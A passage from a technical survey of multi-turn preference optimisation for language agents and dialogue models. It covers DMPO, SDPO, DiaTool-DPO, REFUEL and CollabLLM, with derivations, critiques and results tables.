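| None | Merged | 58.2% | 66.1% | 70.8% |
| 10% | Previous policy | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 10% | Merged | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | Previous policy | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 30% | Merged | 53.0% | 57.4% | 58.9% |

Iterative DPO kept improving with clean labels, but with one label in ten flipped, it peaked in the second round and then declined. Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in multi-turn dialogue, where iterative DPO's score rose and then fell below its starting point.

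TPMM-DPO, Fu and Xue's method, replaces the reference with a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far. It learns the weights from preference data, with a bonus for spreading them out, because otherwise nearly all the weight goes to one policy. A plain average did worse, reaching 63.7% in the third round with 10% of labels flipped. Merging also helped by 7 points when no labels were flipped, so it must do more than limit the effect of noisy labels. Perhaps a reference that lags behind the policy works better than either extreme.

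Random flips weaken the correct signal without reversing it until half the labels are wrong, so they are a mild error, but the bias from random users is systematic. If M-DPO is run on the clarifying question for three rounds, with an updated reference and fresh, unflipped labels each time, the question still wins 42.8% of its comparisons with the direct answer. Each round therefore lowers the log-odds of asking by 0.29, and the model asks 43%, then 36%, then 30% of the time. The correct sequence is 73%, 88% and 95%. A merged reference would slow this decline, but every round would still push the model in the wrong direction.

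## What can be learned from a fixed set of conversation pairs?

Training in rounds requires a person or program to hold new conversations after every update. Many developers have only conversations they collected once, and want to train on those. An offline loss needs only pairs of recorded trajectories and the probabilities that the policy and the reference policy give to the replies in them. Researchers first developed such losses for agents, because a program can often score an agent's run, and later adapted them to dialogue.

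### Expert runs against failed runs

An early example is ETO, or exploration-based trajectory optimization, which Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Trial and Error*. They first fine-tuned a model on expert runs (behavioural cloning). The model then attempted every training task once, and the environment scored each attempt from 0 to 1. If the expert's and the model's scores on a task differed, the two runs formed a pair, with the higher-scoring run as the winner. Song and colleagues trained on these pairs with plain DPO, using the probability of the whole run and skipping the environment's tokens. Xiong and colleagues later derived this formula as M-DPO, but *Trial and Error* does not examine when it is valid.

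The tests used three simulated environments. In WebShop, an agent looks for a product that matches a description (expert runs average about 5 turns). In ScienceWorld, it carries out school science experiments by typing commands (about 14 turns), and in ALFWorld it does household chores the same way (about 10 turns). ETO raised the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score from 0.631 to 0.674 on WebShop, and from 0.530 to 0.650 on ScienceWorld tasks of a kind absent from training. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, ETO raised the score from 0.672 to 0.724, whereas PPO lowered it to 0.291.

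Repeating the procedure helped only briefly. Each round produced new failures, but the expert runs stayed the same. Scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds and began to fall after the third. On ALFWorld only the first round helped, and the next two left the model worse than behavioural cloning had. Song and colleagues think the model overfitted to the limited set of contrasts. ETO needs a competent starting model. When Song and colleagues skipped behavioural cloning and paired the untuned model's own runs, its WebShop score fell from 0.179 to 0.125.

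The ETO paper acknowledges that its method treats a failed run as wrong from the first action, although the agent may have gone wrong only halfway through. It therefore also tests pairs of single actions, labelled by the final reward. The WebShop score fell to 0.083 with the same training settings and reached 0.628 with gentler ones, no better than behavioural cloning. The paper suggests that the final reward may be a poor measure of a single action.

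### Deriving DMPO

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, argue that plain DPO is unsuitable for several turns because its partition function depends on the state. Their loss, DMPO, gets rid of this dependence by changing the KL penalty. The usual penalty compares the probabilities of replies. DMPO's penalty compares how often each policy reaches a given state and gives a given reply there, a quantity called the state-action occupancy measure:

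$$d^\pi(s,a)=\frac{p_0+\gamma p_1+\gamma^2 p_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}p_{T-1}}{1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ at turn $t$ and gives reply $a$ there. Turns count from 0, $T$ is their number, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later turns count less. Dividing by the total weight makes the occupancies sum to one. Each turn has a reward $r(s,a)$, and the objective is

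$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\big[r(s,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(d^\pi\,\|\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big).$$

This looks like DPO's single-reply problem, with a state and reply together in place of the reply. The same algebra gives

$$d^*(s,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta},\qquad r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{d^*(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)}+\beta\log Z.$$

The sum in $Z$ now runs over all states and replies, so $Z$ is a single constant.

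The constant $\beta\log Z$ still has to cancel. The Bradley-Terry model compares the discounted sums of rewards in two runs, and every turn contributes its own discounted copy of the constant. With $\gamma=0.9$, a three-turn run contains $1+0.9+0.81=2.71$ copies and a five-turn run contains 4.10, so subtraction leaves 1.39 copies. Shi and colleagues therefore use length normalisation, which divides each run's sum by the sum of its discount weights. Every run then contains exactly one copy, and the constant cancels.

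Next come the occupancies. The state is the whole conversation so far, so only one sequence of replies and messages leads to it. The factors for the environment's messages cancel in the ratio, as they did for M-DPO:

$$\log\frac{d^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_t,a_t)}=\sum_{k=0}^{t}\ell_k,\qquad\text{where}\quad \ell_k=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k\mid s_k)}.$$

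The first reply's log-ratio appears in the sum for every turn, while the last reply's appears only in the sum for the last turn. Adding up the discounted terms gives each reply a weight $\phi$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\,\ell_t^w-\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\,\ell_t^l\right)\right],\qquad \phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

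For $\gamma=0.9$ and $T=3$, the denominator is $1-0.729=0.271$. The weights are 1 for the first reply, $0.9\times0.19/0.271\approx0.63$ for the second and $0.81\times0.1/0.271\approx0.30$ for the third. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the weights approach 1, 0.67 and 0.33. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the first reply counts. In practice, DMPO is plain trajectory-level DPO with more weight on early replies.

### Does the derivation hold?

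The formula for $d^*$ may give an occupancy that no policy can produce. Suppose the reference opens with A or B equally often, each opening has one possible follow-up, and we ignore discounting. Each opening and each follow-up then has an occupancy of 25%. Let the follow-up to A earn a reward of 1 and everything else 0, with $\beta=1$. The formula gives the follow-up to A an occupancy of 48% and the other three 17% each. But every conversation that opens with A contains exactly one opening and one follow-up, so their occupancies have to be equal. Shi and colleagues concede that the optimum may be out of reach, because each new state contains the previous one, and call the loss a good approximation without saying how good.

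Because of length normalisation, DMPO also assumes that a judge compares the discounted average reward per turn instead of the total. In the clarifying-question example, the direct answer is one turn worth 3. If the model asks the question and the user answers it, the model's two replies earn 0 and then 10, and with $\gamma=0.9$ their average is $(0+0.9\times10)/1.9\approx4.7$. Asking still scores higher, but by 1.7 points instead of 7. If the second reply earned only 6, the average would be 2.8, and DMPO would assume that judges usually prefer the direct answer, although the clarified conversation's total reward is twice as high.

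Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) object in *SDPO* that nothing justifies this normalisation except that it makes the constant cancel, and this objection seems right. They also say that DMPO discounts twice, once in the occupancy and once in the sum of rewards. That claim seems wrong, because the discount in the occupancy cancels in the ratio.

It is also unclear whether plain DPO needed this repair. Xiong and colleagues' derivation of the same loss holds in deterministic environments, even when trajectories differ in length, and simulated shops and text games are mostly deterministic. When users' replies are random, DMPO has the same bias as M-DPO. In the clarifying-question example, only the first reply involves a choice, and its weight is always 1. The two losses are therefore identical, and the model asks 43% of the time instead of 73%.

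### Small gains and long losing runs

Shi and colleagues compared the losses in two settings. In the noisy setting, many of the losing runs contained repeated actions or meaningless words. The table shows average rewards for the noisy setting over three random seeds. "Unseen" tasks are of a kind not in the training data.

| Test | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Llama 2 7B, DMPO | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, DMPO |
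|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, but the largest difference, 0.041 on seen ALFWorld tasks with Llama 2, favours DPO.

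In the clean setting, which leaves out the noisy losing runs, DMPO scored 0.701 on WebShop and ETO 0.698, both with Llama 2. WebShop has 200 test tasks, so one task going from complete failure to complete success would change the average by 0.005, more than the gap between the methods. DMPO had a clearer lead on seen ScienceWorld tasks, 0.724 against 0.685. However, Song and colleagues had reported a higher score for ETO on the same test, 0.738. Their fine-tuned starting model was also much better, at 0.674 against 0.568, so the starting point probably matters more here than the choice of loss. Cleaning the data also raised DMPO's scores, by about 5% on WebShop and 11% on ScienceWorld.

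The better evidence for DMPO concerns long losing runs. Shi and colleagues sorted the noisy losing runs into three groups by length and trained Mistral on equal numbers of pairs from each. DPO's score on ScienceWorld fell as the losing runs got longer, while DMPO's stayed fairly steady. They attribute this to the normalisation, which removes the leftover constant.

A simpler explanation may be enough. Suppose a losing run has ten turns, the winning run has three, and training lowers every log-ratio by 0.1, for good and bad replies alike. The losing run's sum falls by 1.0 and the winner's by only 0.3, so plain DPO's margin improves by $0.7\beta$ although the model has learned nothing about which replies are better. With DMPO's weights at $\gamma=0.9$, which add up to 4.65 for ten turns and 1.93 for three, the margin improves by $0.27\beta$. DMPO therefore reduces this effect of length without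 removing it. Averaging the log-ratios over the turns removes it. *When and What to Teach* (2026), a paper on training web agents, uses such an average together with trimmed trajectories.

### Training only on the part that differs

Ma and colleagues work on social dialogue. Their test, SOTOPIA, gives two characters private goals in a shared scene, such as a negotiation, and GPT-4o rates how well each character reaches its goal, from 0 to 10. They see two problems with comparing whole conversations. Good turns in a losing conversation count as bad, and a conversation may win only because the other speaker behaved differently. SDPO, or segment-level DPO, builds its pairs as follows:

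1. Take a conversation in which the model scored below 7 on its goal.
2. GPT-4o finds a turn that mattered for the goal and could have been better.
3. The model continues the conversation from just before that turn, five times.
4. The best of the five becomes the winner if it scores higher than the original.
5. GPT-4o selects the part of the winner that made the difference, and the pair consists of this segment and an equally long one from the loser.

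The loss is then M-DPO's, restricted to the segments. If the faulty turn is number $e$ and each segment has $m$ replies,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=e}^{e+m-1}\big(\ell_t^w-\ell_t^l\big)\right)\right].$$

Ma and colleagues derive the SDPO loss from DMPO's occupancy measure and use segments of equal length to cancel the constant. However, each occupancy ratio includes the earlier replies, so the substitution should weight three replies 3, 2 and 1 rather than equally. M-DPO's derivation supports the loss better. In a deterministic environment, $\beta$ times the best policy's log-ratio for a reply equals the change in value from one state to the next, so the sum over a segment is the total change in value. The SDPO loss is then correct if the label marks the segment that left the conversation in a better position, even if the segments differ in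 length.

In the experiments, they did have to match. The table shows goal scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on the same pairs, with different parts of each conversation included in the loss. In self-chat, the model plays both characters.

| Turns in the loss | Self-chat | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First differing turn only (turn-level DPO) | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| 3 losing, 3 winning | 8.40 | 8.10 |
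| 5 losing, 5 winning | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Segment selected by GPT-4o, equal lengths | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| 1 losing, 3 winning | 7.77 | 7.68 |
| 3 losing, 5 winning | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| 3 losing, 1 winning | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| 5 losing, 3 winning | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Everything from the faulty turn on | 8.19 | 7.97 |

Training collapsed in exactly the two cases where the losing segment was longer, which is what the shortcut of lowering every probability would produce.

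Behavioural cloning alone scored 7.81 in self-chat. ETO, which trains on pairs of complete conversations sampled from the start, scored 8.29. DMPO scored 8.28 on the same pairs, so its turn weights made almost no difference. Starting the new samples at the faulty turn and training on everything from there on scored 8.19, which is no better than ETO. SDPO's improvement to 8.56 came from leaving out the later part of the conversation. With GPT-4o as the partner, SDPO led ETO by only 0.11 points, and each figure comes from a single test.

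SDPO depends on GPT-4o finding the right turn. Three of the researchers checked 40 pairs and on average judged its choice correct in 68%, debatable in 27% and wrong in 5%. GPT-4o also played the partner in some of the training conversations and rated the results, so its preferences affect every stage. Starting at the faulty turn leaves the partner less room to vary, but picking the best of five continuations still favours those in which the partner happened to cooperate.

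The model scored 8.11 in self-chat when trained on winning continuations written by GPT-4-turbo, compared with 8.42 when trained on its own, even though the GPT-4-turbo continuations themselves scored higher. They were much less probable under the model than the losing continuations, and Ma and colleagues suspect that this gap caused the lower self-chat score. Excellent conversations written by someone else may therefore be less useful for preference training than decent ones written by the model itself.

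### When the winner is always longer

In some datasets, winning and losing dialogues differ systematically in length. *DiaTool-DPO* teaches an assistant with access to tools, such as a booking system, when to ask for missing details, when to call a tool and when to decline. It uses 16,794 automatically generated pairs, each matching a request with one suitable dialogue and one unsuitable one. If a request lacks a required detail, the assistant asks for it in the winning dialogue and calls the tool with an invented value in the losing one. If no tool fits, the assistant declines in the winning dialogue and carries on in the losing one. Winning dialogues are therefore longer when the assistant has to ask for details (an average of 4.1 turns, compared with 2.8) and shorter when it has to decline (1 turn, compared with 2.3).

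*DiaTool-DPO* argues that the extra turns inflate the margin in the first group, so the loss treats those pairs as easy and the model learns little from them. It therefore divides DMPO-style turn weights by their sum, $\psi$, so that the weights in every dialogue add up to one. Its weights omit the factor $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and three turns, they are 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. The loss also subtracts a constant $\rho$ from the margin, so the winner has to lead by more.

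| Training of Llama 3 8B | Asks for missing details | Declines when no tool fits | Calls the tool correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.639 | 0.826 | 0.843 |
| More fine-tuning, on the winners | 0.806 | 0.913 | 0.457 |
| DPO without the additions | 0.806 | 0.870 | 0.857 |
| With turn weights | 0.778 | 0.870 | 0.857 |
| With turn weights and $\psi$ | 0.833 | 0.870 | 0.843 |
| With turn weights, $\psi$ and $\rho$ | 0.917 | 0.913 | 0.857 |

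Training the model to imitate the winning conversations taught it to ask questions but nearly halved its success at calling tools. Preference training avoided this drop because, in some pairs, the losing conversation contains an unnecessary question. This is the clearest benefit in the table, and plain DPO is enough to achieve it.

The effects of the additions are harder to judge. The scores in the first two columns are consistent with tests of 36 and 23 questions, so the apparent harm from the turn weights amounts to one question, as does the difference between 0.870 and 0.913. In the first column, the model trained with the complete loss answered four more questions correctly than the one trained with plain DPO, but this result comes from a single training run. The test also supplies a correct history for every turn, so an early mistake can't affect later turns. The authors suggest that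 this is why weighting early turns made so little difference.

### Finer comparisons

Work from 2026 mostly treats trajectory-level DPO as too coarse and tries to identify which turns deserve more weight. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) examines the same problem in reinforcement learning, where routine turns add noise to training but, on average, no signal.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents*, propose weighting turns by the model's own confidence. They average the reference policy's log-probability over the tokens of each turn, then give more weight to turns whose average is below a threshold. They argue that the model has already learned the turns it assigns high probability to. But a model that habitually guesses what an ambiguous request means will also assign high probability to those guesses, so the method would give less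 weight to turns that should change.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) instead matches similar steps in the winning and losing runs and adds a DPO loss for each matched pair. On GAIA, a test of assistants that use tools, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 21.3% with trajectory-level DPO alone and 36.2% with the matched-step loss added. Giving more weight to pairs that were still difficult for the model raised the score to 41.7%. However, the steps in a matched pair follow different histories, so their partition functions do not cancel and DPO's derivation does not justify the added loss. The runs were also fresh samples from the current policy, so the result does not show what a model can learn from a fixed dataset.

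Chen and Yuille (2026) avoid the problem of different histories in *Agentic-DPO*. At every step of an expert run, the model proposes four actions, and the method pairs the expert's action with the most probable proposal that differs from it, which becomes the loser. Both actions follow the same history, so the partition function cancels, and training doesn't require running the environment. On the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers, this raised a 9-billion-parameter model's success rate from 21.7% to 41.4%, compared with 40.0% for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares groups of attempts. Song and colleagues had failed with pairs of single actions, but Chen and Yuille also kept training the model to imitate the expert and varied the format of the actions. They assume that any different action is worse, which is reasonable for a tool call with a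 wrong argument but less so for conversation, where two different questions can both be good.

Another option is to use separate losses for the questions and the final answer. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2025) trains a model to find out what a user wants before it responds. For each task, the model holds ten conversations with a simulated user. The winner is the conversation that makes an ideal answer most probable. A model that can see the user's profile writes that ideal answer. One DPO loss covers the questions and another covers the final answers, with adjustable weights. A single trajectory-level loss would penalise good questions whenever a bad answer followed them. The method improved on earlier ones by 9.32%.

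### Replies missing from the data

Changing the weights or segments cannot add information that the recorded conversations lack. Suppose the model in the clarifying-question example could also give its best guess and end with a short question. If no recorded conversation contains such a reply, the data are the same whether users would find it helpful or confusing, so any offline loss trains the same model in both cases. The model may still generalise from similar replies, but the data cannot show whether it has done so correctly.

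Preference training can make replies that are absent from the training data more likely. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, give an example in which replies A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The only training pair prefers B to A. If both A and B fall to 0.2, the DPO loss improves because B has become more likely relative to A, but C rises to 0.6 although nobody judged it. They add a penalty for changing the combined probability of the two replies in a pair. In the example, this keeps C near 0.3 but doesn't show whether C is a good reply.

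The same limit applies to states, because the DMPO loss contains terms only for states in the recorded runs. Shi and colleagues argue that the occupancy constraint steers a model back towards the expert's path after a mistake, but the loss can directly teach recovery only from those recorded states. A trained model's own replies will lead it into conversations that the dataset does not cover.

Even the replies that appear in the data can misrepresent users. In the *DiaTool-DPO* data, users always end up supplying a missing detail when the assistant asks for it, because every winning dialogue of this kind continues to a completed tool call. In the clarifying-question example, asking would be worth 10 if every user replied, and a model trained on such users should almost always ask. If only one real user in five replied, asking would be worth 2, less than the 3 for answering directly. The recorded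 pairs would look the same whether every real user replied or only one in five did.

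## Can paired continuations show which turn mattered?

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that if training spreads one final reward over all the turns of a conversation, a useful question, a mistake and the later repair of that mistake all get the same credit. Paired continuations test one reply at a time. The model gives two different replies to the same history, and both conversations run to their end. Because the history is the same, any difference in how well the conversations end on average is due to the replies.

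REFUEL, Gao and colleagues' method, trains on such pairs. It generates the shared histories with the model being trained, because stored histories cause a separate problem.

### Covariate shift

The simplest way to train on a stored dialogue is to keep everything up to the last user message and compare only final replies. Gao and colleagues describe this as common practice, and the original DPO paper used it on dialogue data. But an older model wrote the earlier replies in the stored dialogue, while in use the new model has to continue from its own earlier replies and users' reactions to them. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift. If the older model never asked clarifying questions, for instance, no stored dialogue contains a user's answer to one, so the new model gets no practice in using such answers.

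The effect builds up over a conversation. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a model learns only from an expert's histories, its errors can grow with the square of the conversation's length. If it trains on histories it helped to produce, they grow only in proportion to the length. Suppose a model goes wrong in 1% of turns on familiar histories, and after its first mistake every later turn goes wrong too, because the history no longer resembles the training data. A 10-turn conversation then contains 0.53 bad turns on average, and a 20-turn conversation contains 1.97, nearly four times as many. If the model could recover from its own mistakes, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

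Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far a student model's histories drift from those of the expert it learned to imitate when fixing software bugs. The histories became slightly more alike until about turn 10, diverged sharply until turn 30, and kept diverging after that. To address this, they had the student start a run and the expert take over at a random point, then trained the student only on the expert's part. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on 1,922 runs, half of which it had started itself, fixed 39.0% of the bugs in a standard test, compared with 36.0% after training on 3,000 runs by the expert alone. Training on the student's own successful runs from start to finish made it much worse, so familiar histories are not enough without some sign of which replies to them are good.

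### How REFUEL works

REFUEL gets that sign by comparing two of the model's own replies. Each training pair takes five steps:

1. The current policy $\pi_t$ holds a conversation of $H$ turns with a simulated user, starting from a stored opening prompt.
2. The method picks one turn $h$ at random.
3. It returns to the history $s_h$ just before that turn. The policy gives a second reply, $a'_h$, and the conversation continues to the end again.
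4. A reward model scores both finished conversations, $\tau$ and $\tau'$.
5. Training adjusts the policy's probabilities for the two replies at turn $h$ so that the difference in their log-ratios matches the difference in the two scores.

Step 3 is easy with a language model, because developers only have to feed it the transcript up to that point. The step would not work with a real person, who would remember the first version.

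To see why step 5 is the right target, start with the problem that each round tries to solve. At every history $s$, the next policy should maximise the Q-value without moving far from the current policy:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\big]-\frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)[s].$$

This is the single-reply problem behind DPO, with the Q-value as the reward, the current policy as the reference and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$. Its solution is $\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)=\pi_t(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)}/Z(s)$. Taking logarithms gives

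$$Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)=\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)}+\frac{1}{\eta}\log Z(s).$$

Both replies follow the same history, so the term with $Z(s)$ is the same for both and cancels when we subtract:

$$Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)-Q^{\pi_t}(s,a')=\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)}{\pi_t(a\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(a'\mid s)}{\pi_t(a'\mid s)}\right].$$

M-DPO also involved the partition functions of later turns, which dropped out only if the environment was deterministic. These functions do not appear in REFUEL because later replies affect only the scores.

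Each Q-value on the left is an average over all the ways the conversation could continue, so the score of a single continuation, $r(\tau)$, equals the Q-value of its reply plus noise that averages to zero. The same holds for $r(\tau')$, so the difference between the scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the Q-values. REFUEL uses it as the target of a least-squares fit:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{REFUEL}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(a_h\mid s_h)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a'_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(a'_h\mid s_h)}\right]-\big[r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big]\right)^2\right].$$

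If the model predicts $d$, the true difference in Q-values is $\Delta$ and the noise is $\xi$, then the expected loss on a pair is $\mathbb{E}[(d-\Delta-\xi)^2]=(d-\Delta)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)$. Training can't change the variance term, so the expected loss is lowest at $d=\Delta$ however unpredictable the user is.

REFUEL collects new pairs in every round, so its targets keep up with the policy, unlike the played-out labels in Education Dialogue.

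### One round on the clarifying question

Suppose the policy asks and answers with probability 0.5 each, and $\eta=1$. In half of the pairs, the two replies are the same, so these pairs provide no training signal. In the other half, the target averages 1, which is the correct value. After three rounds, the policy therefore asks 95% of the time, whereas M-DPO reduced that rate to 30%.

The squared error matters as much as the pairing. If developers collected the same continuations, marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as the winner and ran DPO with $\beta=1$, the model would learn to ask the question 40% of the time, because the question would win 40% of its comparisons with the direct answer. The shared history would still remove the partition function, but win-or-lose labels don't record the size of each win.

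Unbiased estimates can still be very noisy. The target in the example is always either 7 or −3, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so estimating its mean to within half a point takes about 100 pairs in which one response asks a question and the other answers directly. A policy that asks only 5% of the time produces such a pair in fewer than 10% of its attempts.

REFUEL also depends on the reward model. If noisy raters have distorted the model's scores, REFUEL will fit the wrong values, and the distortion won't make the fit less accurate.

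### The guarantee and its coverage condition

Gao and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of REFUEL's policies does nearly as well as any policy that the training data cover. One part of the possible shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, and the other depends on how accurately the regression predicts differences in Q-values on the policy's own conversations.

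Coverage means that the training policies sometimes produce every history and reply that the comparison policy produces. Without it, the theorem doesn't apply. The rarer those histories and replies are in training, the weaker the guarantee. For example, if the comparison policy always asks a clarifying question and a training policy asks 1% of the time, that reply is 100 times as common under the comparison policy, and the effect of regression errors can be ten times as large (the square root of 100).

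Coverage is harder to achieve in long conversations because the mismatch between the policies multiplies with each turn. If a comparison policy is twice as likely as the training policy to give each of its replies, it is $2^9=512$ times as likely to reach a particular history at turn 10. When the reply at turn 10 is included, the ratio is $2^{10}$, and regression errors can matter $\sqrt{2^{10}}=32$ times as much.

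As with MTPO, the bound is too loose to predict how long training takes. With five turns, two rounds and 100-token replies from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the first part of the bound alone is more than 200 times the largest effect one reply can have on the score. The theorem also assumes that training starts from a policy that picks replies uniformly at random, whereas a real model starts out far better.

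The analysis does identify a practical advantage over methods with a critic. A critic has to predict that a conversation about a very hard problem will score badly whatever the model says next, but REFUEL doesn't, because the difficulty lowers both continuations' scores equally and cancels out when they are compared. For a simple class of policies, Gao and colleagues show that REFUEL therefore needs a weaker assumption than natural policy gradient, an older reinforcement learning method, about what the model can represent.

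### Win rates turn by turn

For their main experiment, Gao and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on opening prompts from UltraInteract, a collection of complex reasoning tasks. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 simulated the user for up to five turns, and an existing reward model, ArmoRM, scored the conversations. Each of the two training rounds used about 64,000 pairs and took two hours of optimization on eight graphics processors.

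The researchers trained the baselines with DPO or REBEL, an earlier method by some of them that applies the same least-squares loss to single replies, and tried several kinds of data with each. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's conversations to the untrained model's at each of five turns, over 500 test prompts. "Stored" histories come from the dataset, and "own" histories come from the model in training. Where the loss covers any turn, the researchers continued the conversation to its end from both replies.

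| Loss | Histories | Turns trained | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stored | Last | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO | Own | Last | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| DPO | Stored | Any | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| REBEL | Stored | Last | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL | Own | Last | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
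| REBEL | Stored | Any | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL | Own | Any | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, no further training | – | – | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Training on stored replies as well as stored histories did worse still, averaging 45.8% with DPO and 46.7% with REBEL, below the untrained model.

REBEL's first row and the last three rows before the 70-billion-parameter model show the separate effects of REFUEL's two ingredients. Using the model's own conversation histories instead of stored ones adds 2.7 points to REBEL's average. Training any turn on its final result also adds 2.7 points, and doing both adds 5.1. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one cell. At turn 5, REFUEL is less than a point ahead of REBEL trained on the last turn of its own conversations.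 Its advantage is clearest at turns 3 and 4.

The gain from training on a model's own histories may not come entirely from reducing covariate shift. About 54% of the stored conversations had one turn and only 3% had five, while the own-history methods trained on nearly equal numbers of each length. Their training included far more long conversations, which could also explain why REBEL with stored histories did best at turn 1 and fell behind later. The own-history methods also trained on histories made with the same simulated user that was used in the test. A fairer comparison would use stored conversations with the same mix of lengths.

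REFUEL's small model beat the 70-billion-parameter model at turns 4 and 5, although it was well behind on average. In the paper's sample conversations, the baselines often restarted a calculation when the user asked a follow-up question, while REFUEL's model built on its earlier results.

In a second experiment, the user's questions came unchanged from the datasets, whatever the model had said. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the untrained model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and the best baseline won 80.2%. On UltraInteract the figures were 79.6% and 73.4%. Because the questions were fixed, these improvements can't come from drawing information out of users. REBEL won only 34.4% on UltraInteract when trained at any turn on stored histories, compared with 70.4% when trained on the last turn alone, so looking ahead from stored histories doesn't always help.

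The first experiment hardly tests that ability either. The simulated user was prompted to ask another question at every turn, so a model that asked for a missing detail would usually get a question back.

### Look-ahead scoring in CollabLLM

*CollabLLM* (Wu et al., ICML 2025) tests it more directly. GPT-4o mini plays a user with a hidden goal, such as getting a particular article written, and is prompted to start with vague requests. Each conversation's score is the quality of the final result plus a judge model's rating of how engaging the assistant was, minus a penalty for length.

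Wu and colleagues score a reply by simulating three continuations of up to two further exchanges and averaging their scores. At each turn, an assistant model proposes several replies. The best and worst replies form a DPO pair, and the conversation continues from the best one. GPT-4o wrote the assistant's side of the initial dataset, which has 500 conversations and roughly 2,300 to 2,600 turns per task. Online training then used conversations held by the Llama model itself.

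Averaging before choosing a winner reduces the bias that affected DPO on single continuations. In the clarifying-question example, the question beats the direct answer if at least one of three simulated users replies, because its average is then at least 3.3, compared with 3 for the direct answer. This happens 78% of the time, up from 40% with a single continuation. But three samples are not always enough. If the direct answer were worth 3.5, asking would still be better on average, but the question would win only if at least two users replied, which happens 35% of the time.

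The table shows the simulated results for Llama 3.1 8B. Document quality is BLEU, a measure of overlap with the target article.

| Training | Document quality | Code that passes its tests | Correct maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| None, but prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Imitating the best-scored replies | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% |
| DPO on the initial dataset | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% |
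| DPO with further online training | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |

Online DPO improved on the prompted model by 18.5% on average across the three tasks, but the absolute gains are small. In mathematics, it solved eight more of the 200 problems. Online training helped a little on every task. This would be expected if GPT-4o's histories caused covariate shift, but the online model had also trained for longer. The judge's rating of interactivity rose most, by 46.3%, which is less surprising because engagement was part of the training score.

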